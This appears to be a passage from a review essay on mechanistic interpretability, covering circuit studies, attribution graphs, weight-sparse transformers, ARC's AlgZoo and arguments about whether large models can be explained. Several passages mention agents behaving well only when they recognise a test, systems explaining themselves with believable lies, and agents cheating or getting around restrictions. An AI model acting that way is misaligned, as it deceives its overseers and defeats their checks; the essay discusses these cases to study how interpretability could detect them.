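The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. At the end of the sentence, others use this information to turn attention away from "John". The "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

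The researchers also found two unexpected groups of heads. One group, the backup heads, took over the copying when all the name movers were ablated at once, so the logit difference fell by only 5%. The other group pushed against the right answer, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident.

The circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference, and each of its heads contributed at least 1% in the minimality test. It did less well on completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups, affected the circuit and the model similarly. But when the researchers searched for sets that made the two differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09, almost as much as the model's full logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common.

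The explanation also covers only attention. The researchers left the MLP blocks in place while studying it, and the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP block after the first.

Still, the circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the milk, and the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. Researchers still use the task to test new methods, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

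### Several circuits for one behaviour

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was 0.46 away. Faithfulness alone would therefore favor the simpler circuit, even though it is the worse explanation.

The completeness test distinguished the two circuits when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but both circuits failed about equally badly on the worst sets. Nobody can check every set, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

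Redundancy is one reason several circuits can pass the same test. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits and answers correctly if either one works. Each is perfectly faithful alone, so two researchers could each find a different one and believe they had the whole explanation.

Patching can give opposite results for the same sub-circuit when a model has two that can each produce the right answer. If a researcher patches a wrong output from the first sub-circuit into a correct run, the answer stays correct because the second still works, so the first looks irrelevant. Patching a correct output from the first into a failed run corrects the answer, which makes the first look like the whole mechanism.

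In this example, an account that includes both sub-circuits is better. But some of the variation between accounts comes from researchers' choices, such as which sentences to average over or whether to treat a whole head as one component. A claim like "this is the circuit for choosing the name" is therefore incomplete without the dataset and the type of ablation. These choices matter a lot to someone who plans to remove a behaviour by deleting its circuit, because a backup may take over, though they may not matter to someone who wants to predict the model's answers to ordinary sentences.

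### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used the same methods to study how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, answers multiple-choice exam questions. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. To answer these questions, a model has to work out which answer is right and then produce the matching letter, and smaller models fail at the second step. A 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, barely above chance, while the full model did so 68% of the time.

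Each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so the researchers could calculate how much each one directly raised the correct letter's logit. Of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Patching these 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance on six topics that the researchers had chosen because Chinchilla did well on them.

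The "correct letter" heads were the most interesting. They attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues found that the signals these heads use to find the letter could be compressed into three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item".

The heads seem to respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the specific letters that label the answers. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the performance. They wrote a six-line program that describes such a head, but warn that it is only roughly right and may not predict what the head does with a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

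The researchers had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They also deliberately left out how Chinchilla identifies the right answer. So the methods worked on a much larger network, but the resulting explanation covered only the last and most mechanical step of the task.

The analysis also took a lot of manual work, and Lieberum and colleagues called for more automation. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) offers a procedure for part of this work. It ranks heads by a statistic of their outputs, keeps those whose attention fits the task, and ablates them as a group to check that the damage is greater than from ablating comparable random heads. Xu tested it on models of 51 million to 7 billion parameters, the largest of which was a tenth the size of Chinchilla.

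### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a way to trace a model's steps from prompt to output without guessing the mechanism first. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which works as follows:

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks using a small number of active features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what the blocks compute instead of rewriting a single set of activations.
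2. Run the model on one prompt and record which features are active. Wherever they fail to reproduce an MLP block's output, add an "error node" that makes up the difference. Copy the attention patterns from the original model.
3. Calculate the link from each feature s to each later feature t as A = a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is the weight between them. A feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the later feature's input.
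4. Delete the nodes and links that matter least. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Group similar features by hand, and test the result by suppressing or boosting those features in the original model.

The result is an attribution graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, using a transcoder with 30 million features.

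One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, though a direct link from Dallas to Austin was also active.

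In another case, Haiku had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They found such features in about half of the poems they studied.

These are examples where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate, from impression rather than formal scoring, that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained researcher usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. But each graph explains only one token, and an agent may write millions of tokens.

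The graphs can fail for several reasons. The transcoder for Haiku had an average reconstruction error of about 22%. In a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks entirely with transcoder features, and the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts. When a request for malicious software was written with scrambled letters, almost all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

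The method also takes attention patterns as given. When Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended and option B is 1945, it answers B. The graph shows that features on the correct option lead to the letter, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Lieberum and colleagues' earlier study of Chinchilla left out much the same step.

The choice of transcoder can also change the explanation. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into features in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model passes the signal along step by step.

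Ameisen and colleagues measured this kind of error by making the same changes in the original model and in the simplified version behind the graph. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn that failing to find a problem using these graphs is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

Some of the gaps are getting smaller. Anthropic researchers have since added attention to the graphs, and Neuronpedia, a website with interpretability tools, offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They show which pairs of features make the model attend from one position to another. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will alter the model's behaviour. If that holds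 up, researchers could use the connections to choose which features to test.

### Networks trained with few connections

Another approach is to train a network so that its circuits are simple from the start. In an ordinary (dense) network, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

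The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task to a set standard while the rest of the model was fixed at its average values over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well overall.

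The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark. This circuit does the task almost perfectly with the rest of the model ablated. Across the researchers' tasks, removing a circuit's few nodes from an otherwise intact model severely hurt the model's performance.

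A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket over 10. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. This is a better test than Wang and colleagues' prediction about repeated names, because few people would have guessed the weakness without seeing the circuit.

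Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues expect that these models will probably never match the most capable AI systems. Scaling weight-sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable also remains a challenge.

The researchers worked out three simple-looking circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things. Even in the bracket circuit, the six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

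Gao and colleagues tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used the same four-layer dense model, so it is too early to say whether the method works on large ones. The researchers suggest building bridges only for narrow, important behaviours such as deception, which would need less compute.

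*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights rather than circuits for chosen tasks. In weight-sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained, far more than in dense models. This result makes it less likely that Gao and colleagues found readable circuits only because they picked easy tasks. It also suggests that the same approach won't work directly on the dense models that companies use.

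### A score of zero

In his late 2025 personal essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks. He wrote that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can come up with.

One of the two kinds of test Gao has in mind is to replace the model's activations with values predicted from written explanations of its features, and check whether the model still performs as well. Tigges and colleagues later ran a limited version of this test, one neuron at a time.

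The other is causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. Suppose that, according to an explanation of GPT-2 small, a certain head passes on only the position of the repeated name. Replacing the head's output with its output on another sentence that has the repeated name in the same position should then leave the model's answer unchanged. A full test makes all the allowed swaps at once, so small errors anywhere can add up.

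Gao sees the zero as room for progress. If existing methods passed every test, researchers couldn't tell whether a new one was better. They can use weaker tests for now and move to stricter ones as methods improve. He points out that AI capabilities advanced quickly without an agreed definition of AGI.

Gao also thinks the field has moved in this direction. The 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small had over two dozen heads, each with 64 channels, and didn't explain the MLP blocks. The weight-sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and they passed a slightly stricter ablation test. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be readable while Wang and colleagues explained an existing one.

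This is a reasonable case for continuing the research, but a score of zero doesn't show how far there is to go. One reader replied that being sure of an answer about a model requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could make the answer wrong. Backup heads and heads that push against the right answer make this hard in practice. Gao himself says full understanding might not be possible.

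### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, tested whether very small networks can be fully understood. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

ARC counts something as an explanation of a model's accuracy if someone can use it to estimate that accuracy from the weights, without running the model on examples. The usual alternative is random sampling, where someone runs the model on random inputs and counts the correct answers. For a model that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 runs give an estimate that is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. A good explanation should give an estimate at least as accurate with the same amount of computation.

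ARC sets a higher standard for full understanding, called surprise accounting. Each yes-or-no fact about the weights that an explanation requires checking adds one bit to a total, and more precise facts add more. Any accuracy the explanation doesn't account for also adds to the total. The total should be no higher than the number of bits of selection that training needed to produce the model.

The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and receives two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC showed that its output always depends on a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, the model is always right. In the other two, it would always be right if a₀ and a₁ were equal, and they match to about 1 part in 2,048. From that mismatch, ARC calculated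 an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The checks used about 40 bits, which is plausibly as many as training needed, so ARC considers the model fully understood.

A 32-parameter model that handles three numbers took much more work. ARC roughly matched sampling by using approximate symmetries in the weights, and thinks it more or less understands the model.

The next model ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what five of the neurons compute. One approximately tracks the largest number so far, ignoring the most recent, and others track the largest number with one of the inputs left out. ARC used this idea to build a model by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC couldn't use what it knew to estimate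 the trained model's accuracy well. It has challenged other researchers to match random sampling on this model, and says that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so a full explanation of a language model would have to cover mechanisms at least as complicated as those in the AlgZoo models. ARC therefore considers understanding the AlgZoo models practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. That seems right, and it suggests that a full explanation of today's large models is a very long way off.

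A partial explanation of a model can still support correct predictions. Lindsey and colleagues could not have estimated Haiku's accuracy from its weights, but they correctly predicted what would happen if they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California. The difficulty of explaining a model doesn't depend only on its size. When Gao and colleagues made their sparse models larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models performed better and their circuits became smaller. A small network with dense connections may therefore be harder to explain than a larger one with sparse connections.

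*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) presents a method that estimates a network's average output without sampling, by calculating how each layer transforms the whole range of possible inputs. On wide networks, it takes fewer arithmetic operations than sampling. But these networks have random weights, so unlike the 432-parameter model, they contain no learned mechanisms. The paper conjectures that such methods can match sampling on trained networks if they can use a record of the training.

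Even if that is true, people may not be able to read the result. ARC wants an algorithm that produces such estimates automatically for large models, and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

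## Whether an explanation can stay small enough for people to use

The first of the four premises is that a usable explanation of a general system exists. An algorithm that nobody can read would not satisfy it, even if the algorithm estimated a network's accuracy. Several authors argue that no usable explanation exists for a powerful enough system. If they are right, better methods would not help.

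### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes two claims about superintelligent systems. The first, unexplainability, is that some of their decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

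The argument for unexplainability goes roughly like this:

1. A neural network's decision depends on all its inputs and weights.
2. An explanation that reports all of them is just a copy of the model, which nobody can follow.
3. An explanation that leaves some of them out is less accurate.
4. A useful explanation would have to be shorter than the model without losing any relevant information, so explaining is a form of lossless compression.
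5. No method of lossless compression can shorten every possible sequence of data.
6. So some decisions have no explanation that is both exact and short.

Simple counting proves the claim about compression. There are eight sequences of three bits but only six shorter ones, two of one bit and four of two bits, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter code. The same counting shows that no method can shorten as many as one in 500 long sequences by ten bits or more.

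But most of those sequences are random noise, and a trained network isn't. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a network handles new inputs well only to the extent that it has learned regularities from its training data, and regularities make compression possible. An addition table for clock arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 11 has 144 entries. If the entries were random, a full description would take about 516 bits. But they follow a rule, so "add the two numbers, and subtract 12 if the result is 12 or more" describes the whole table.

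A compressed description may still be incomprehensible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the conjecture is true. So the counting argument doesn't refute the first premise, but the regularities in networks don't establish it either.

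Yampolskiy also demands complete accuracy, which people rarely need. In one of the paper's examples, a lender's network uses 100 facts about an applicant, and the explanation mentions only the top one or two. Yampolskiy objects that the other facts also contributed and the decision might have been different without them. The lender can check how much they matter. Suppose the applicant's score starts at zero, and the lender rejects anyone who ends up below zero. If the top two facts lower the score by 5 and the other 98 together raise it by 1, the top two explain the rejection well. If the top two lower it by only 1 and the other 98 lower it by 4 through many tiny effects, the same explanation is badly misleading.

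The argument for incomprehensibility starts from a different idea of what an explanation is:

1. The ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it was correct. A chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves.
2. Such proofs can be arbitrarily long and complex.
3. People have limited memory, attention and intelligence.
4. So some explanations will be beyond any human.

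Yampolskiy adds that anyone could in principle convert a neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. A system capable of deception might instead explain itself with simple, believable lies.

However, a proof that a move is correct doesn't explain why the system played it. A chess player could check every line of the proof without learning how the network came to consider the sacrifice, while another who couldn't follow the proof might still know that the system searches for continuations that win. The argument also shows that some decisions are beyond human understanding, but not that these include the ones people most need to understand. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts seem to have learned some of them, so people may be able to learn at least part of its superhuman chess knowledge.

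### Explanations that can't grow with the model

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, doesn't demand perfect accuracy but still expects explanations to fall behind:

1. An explanation of a prediction translates the computation into terms its users work with, and leaves most of it out.
2. Too much information overwhelms users, so a useful explanation has a maximum size. Pictures can raise that limit, but only modestly.
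3. Models keep growing.
4. So explanations must leave out more and more, and become further removed from the computation.

A page of text takes up about 2,000 bytes. If each weight takes two bytes, GPT-2 small is about 117,000 times as large as the page, and Chinchilla is 70 million times as large.

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025):

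1. An advanced model's abilities are in its weights, which take up terabytes.
2. People want an explanation they can keep in mind, which means about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
3. If a paragraph captured the model's behaviour, developers could probably replace the model with something far smaller and more efficient.
4. Much of the model's complexity is there to handle cases that no simple rule gets right. As the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2018, if simple rules could detect pedestrians, the problem would have been solved long ago.
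5. So a paragraph will leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks arise.

Both arguments compare the size of the explanation with the size of the whole model, but an explanation doesn't have to replace what it explains. A telephone directory app might hold ten million names and numbers, and nobody could compress those numbers into a paragraph. Yet "it finds the name in an alphabetical list and returns the number next to it" explains every answer the app gives.

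Language models also store many facts, so some of their size may be of this kind. The evidence on whether larger models need longer explanations is mixed. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account for an eight-billion-parameter model's choice between "is" and "are", and the circuits in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers became smaller as the models grew. But inneratom-ai found that larger ordinary models need more neurons per token. A bigger model may well need a longer explanation, but the explanation doesn't always grow in proportion to the model.

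Sarkar thinks that explanations may never keep up with the complexity of AI systems, but that this matters less than it seems. An employee who arrives late can say that the bus was cancelled, and nobody asks what happened in the employee's brain. The answer is enough because it explains why events differed from what the listener expected. Physicists likewise model flowing water with equations that ignore individual molecules.

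The excuse about the bus also relies on what the listener already knows about buses, jobs and people. People have much less background knowledge about language models, and they can't get it by reading the text the models were trained on. Sarkar calculates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the training text of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is stronger for unusual cases. If the directory app has a fault that affects one surname, the one-sentence explanation is wrong for that surname, and nothing in it reveals the fault. If an account of an agent correctly predicts 99.9% of its actions, and the agent takes 10,000 actions in a week, the account will be wrong about ten of them. Any dangerous action may well be among those ten, because the agent's developers would probably have corrected any dangerous behaviour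 they could predict.

Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, uses particle physics to illustrate a different problem. Neural networks are much better than traditional methods at identifying top quarks from the particles the quarks decay into. Physicists can extract a few simple quantities from such a network, but according to Schwartz the network always does better than those quantities alone. Schwartz expects this gap to widen and thinks the unexplained part is what makes the machine powerful.

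This objection is serious for a physicist who wants to learn what the network has discovered. It matters less to someone who wants to know whether an agent will delete files without permission, because the answer may not depend on any knowledge that people lack. Anyone who knows roughly how AlphaZero works can predict that it will beat a strong amateur, even if they can't predict its moves.

### Systems that people have to run

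Another argument comes from the study of complex systems:

1. Some systems allow shortcuts. Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without working through every moment in between.
2. Other systems don't, and the only way to learn their future state is to let them run. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls these systems computationally irreducible. Ecosystems seem to be among them, because their many parts interact and keep changing one another's conditions.
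3. An advanced agent in a complicated environment is more like an ecosystem than a solar system.
4. So the most efficient way to find out exactly what the agent will do is to run it in that environment. Studying its internals provides no shortcut.
5. Only rough models can make reliable predictions about new situations, and those predictions will be limited in scope.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare AI models to complex systems. They think interpretability researchers should start with patterns across many neurons rather than with single neurons or circuits, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule.

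A rough prediction is often enough. Ecologists can predict a forest's mix of species fairly well even when they can't tell which tree will fill a gap. People predict one another from goals and habits without knowing what anyone will say next. A manager who gives an AI agent a week of work needs to know whether it will try to get around its restrictions, but doesn't need to know every command it will type. Predictability is also a matter of degree, since chemists' models often work in new situations and ecologists' often don't. It is hard to know in advance which the study of AI agents will resemble.

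Running the agent may not answer the manager's question either. If the agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, a test gives the wrong answer, and running the agent for real may cause the harm the manager wanted to avoid. If researchers found a part of the network that distinguishes tests from real use, and showed that changing its output changed the agent's behaviour, they would have learned something important even without predicting any of the agent's actions.

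The argument works better against the idea that studying the network is enough. In Vaid's experiments, agents with the same weights cheated or didn't depending largely on what they had seen a teammate do, so a description of the weights alone could not have predicted which agents would cheat.

### Biology and larger structures

Potts discusses the claim that as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them become too complex to be useful. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. They should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly note that researchers can observe a network with complete precision, repeat any experiment exactly and intervene wherever they like.

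This is a good reason to keep trying, and Potts presents the objection as a call to action, not as already refuted. But developers designed the training process, not the mechanisms it produced, and an agent with access to the web isn't a closed system. Biology is also a mixed precedent, because even when biologists know how a new drug works, companies still have to test it on people to find side effects that the mechanism doesn't reveal.

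Biologists manage complexity partly by describing larger structures, such as organs, instead of listing cells. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hopes that neural networks also have such structures. Features often seem to form families whose members differ in a regular way. In an image model, for example, one family may detect the same shape at different angles, and the connections between its members follow the same pattern. Researchers can describe the family once and then specify each member's angle.

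Some language models appear to have neurons for a particular token in a particular language. With 50,000 tokens and 20 languages, that pattern could produce a million features, but one sentence, a list of tokens and a list of languages would describe them all. Olah compares this to a large database, which people can understand despite its many entries because it is organised.

Patterns of connections, which Olah calls motifs, may also recur within a network. If the same features and circuits turn up in different networks, researchers could reuse what they learn from one model on the next. At best, they could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If every model were different, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

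Olah also explains why researchers shouldn't simply start with the larger patterns, which is what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Researchers can easily find misleading evidence for a plausible idea. In an image network, the layer just before the one that detects dog heads detects snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that earlier layer can predict dog heads very accurately, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the layer already contains a dog head detector. Researchers who understand the small parts can check such claims, much as programmers can read machine instructions when necessary, though they rarely do.

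Olah calls all of this extremely speculative. Most of the examples come from image models, and Olah thinks superposition hides similar structures in language models. If Cammarata is right that neurons are mostly readable, that obstacle is smaller than Olah thought. But nobody has yet shown that a large language model as a whole divides into anything like organs.

### Answering one question at a time

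Even if nobody can understand a whole model, most people don't need to. The tenant wants to know where the sixty days came from, and the manager wants to know whether the agent cheated. A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, asked whether researchers might find explanations that each cover a small region of the data, but no single explanation that covers all of it. These partial explanations would be enough for many purposes, as long as people could tell which one applied.

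The commenter who raised the problem of hidden structure doubts that answering one question is much easier. That comment considers three possible goals for the ambitious research Gao defends:

1. One person understands the system well enough to answer any question about it. The commenter thinks this is unattainable, because the world is very detailed, AI systems inherit much of that detail, and no person can hold it all.
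2. A person can answer any particular question, given plenty of time. But being certain of the answer still means ruling out hidden structure everywhere in the network.
3. A person can give answers that are uncertain but much more reliable than those from less ambitious methods. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now thinks that complications such as backup heads make it hard in practice. The commenter also asks why anyone would still call this goal "ambitious".

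Whether a small explanation is enough depends on the question. A researcher can show that a loan classifier uses postcodes by finding one path by which the postcode affects the decision, but showing that it doesn't use them means ruling out every path, including indirect ones through other inputs. Similarly, a single well-tested circuit could show that an agent recognises when it is being tested, but finding any number of harmless circuits would not rule this out.

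Many safety claims are negative in this way, including one of Olah's examples, "a model will never lie". Olah suggests that with a complete set of features, researchers might be able to check such a claim against everything a model could do, but calls the idea vague.

Comparing outputs won't reveal all of a model's hidden structure. Bushnaq conjectures that someone could destroy 95% of GPT-4's circuits without changing its outputs much, because the other 5% might be enough for many of the most common predictions. If this is right, an explanation could reproduce most of what a model writes and still omit most of its mechanisms.

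Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its intermediate steps to match the model's activations at each layer. The second standard is much stricter, but they define it for a given set of inputs, so an explanation could meet it and still miss a mechanism that only other inputs activate.

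It therefore seems that we can't be certain a general system will never do a particular thing. A shop can still let an agent handle refunds, because it can tolerate an occasional mistake. The uncertainty is a much bigger problem when a single failure could be irreversible.

### How errors combine

Even an uncertain answer may rest on many separate descriptions. If an explanation has 100 parts, and the description of each has an independent 97% chance of being correct, the chance that all the descriptions are correct is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

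| Number of parts | Chance that all are right, if each is 97% likely to be right | How likely each must be to be right for a 95% chance that all are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 99.49% |
| 100 | 5% | 99.95% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 99.97% |

The grammatical choice that Arora and colleagues studied shows that an explanation with 200 parts is plausible. The 97% here is the chance that a description is right, whereas Cammarata's figure is the share of poles whose function researchers can describe.

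The calculation fails if the errors are related. If one tool describes all 100 neurons from the same collection of text, a gap in that text could make many descriptions wrong at once. In the extreme case, the descriptions are either all right or all wrong, and the chance that they are all right is 97%. If the neurons form ten families of ten, and each family's description is right or wrong as a unit, the chance is 74%. Families like those Olah describes could therefore make explanations more reliable as well as shorter. But shared errors are harder to notice, because the wrong descriptions may agree with one another.

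Related errors can also make an explanation less likely to be entirely right than independent errors would. If every explanation contained exactly three wrong descriptions out of 100, each description could still be 97% likely to be right, but no explanation would be entirely right.

But not every error matters. An explanation of the tenant's sixty days could still be right even if it misdescribed a neuron for punctuation. A single mistake can ruin a conclusion when each step depends on the one before it, but a conclusion with several independent lines of support may still hold. Researchers can also test an explanation as a whole. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California, the result supported their combined account without requiring every label in it to be correct.

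### General systems that are explainable by design

Developers could also try to design a general system to have a short explanation from the start. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that interpretability should be a design principle rather than a diagnostic tool that researchers add later.

Some AGI researchers favour neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit facts and rules. OpenCog Hyperon, a project led by Ben Goertzel, stores knowledge in a shared graph that logical reasoning, neural networks and other methods can all use. To answer the tenant's question, a neuro-symbolic system might use a neural network to translate the lease into statements such as "subletting requires sixty days' notice". A program would then apply rules to them and record each step.

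That record would faithfully explain the reasoning, because the program would have carried out exactly those steps, but it would not explain the translation. If the network overlooked a "not" in the lease, every recorded step could be valid and the answer still wrong. A general system has to interpret all kinds of text and images, so much of the processing would still happen inside the network, where nobody can read it. The rules could also become too numerous to follow, like the "if" statements in Yampolskiy's enormous tree.

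Neuro-symbolic systems have worked well in narrow areas. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry paired a language model with a program for geometric deduction and produced proofs that people could follow. But no such system has matched mainstream language models across a wide range of tasks.

Weight-sparse transformers are also explainable by design, but they need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao suggests that researchers could build an interpretable version of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, by developing good measures of interpretability and optimising for them. Gao expects that studying it would teach researchers a lot about making an interpretable GPT-2.

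Yampolskiy objects to restricting an AI to decisions it can explain, because the AI would no longer make the best decisions it could, which might itself be unsafe. The strength of this objection depends on the task. A hospital that chose a readable diagnostic system over a better one might harm patients, but Rudin's evidence suggests that a bank would often lose little by choosing a readable system. Sarkar points out that explanations also cost extra for customers who pay for computation, so poorer users may go without them.

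Mainstream agents already do some work in a form that people can read. If an agent writes a program to add up a company's invoices, anyone can read the program and rerun it. The program shows how the agent calculated the total, but if the agent decided to leave out refunds, the program doesn't show why.

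## Using AI to explain AI, and models explaining themselves

If an agent's invoice program leaves out refunds, the company could ask a second AI to find out why. It could also use a translator, a model trained to turn another model's activations into text, or ask the agent itself. All three methods produce readable explanations and can scale in a way that human researchers can't. But a fluent explanation can be wrong, so the company needs a way to check it.

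### Models that describe neurons

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much weaker language model. Their paper, *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, tested the descriptions as follows:

1. Show GPT-4 passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the neuron's activation on each token.
2. Ask for a short description, such as "references to films".
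3. Give GPT-4 the description without the activations, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is roughly the correlation between the neuron's actual activity and the activity predicted from its description. A score of 0.7 means that the description accounts for about half of the variation in the neuron's activity, since 0.7² is 0.49. This project used 0.7 as its threshold for calling a neuron interpretable, and only about 1.7% of neurons met it.

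A low score is hard to interpret because the neuron may have no simple meaning, GPT-4 may have described it badly, or GPT-4 may have used a good description badly. A high score shows only that the description predicts when the neuron is active, not what the neuron does to the output. Tigges and colleagues' later test is better in this respect because it puts the predicted activations back into the model.

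### Agents that run the investigation

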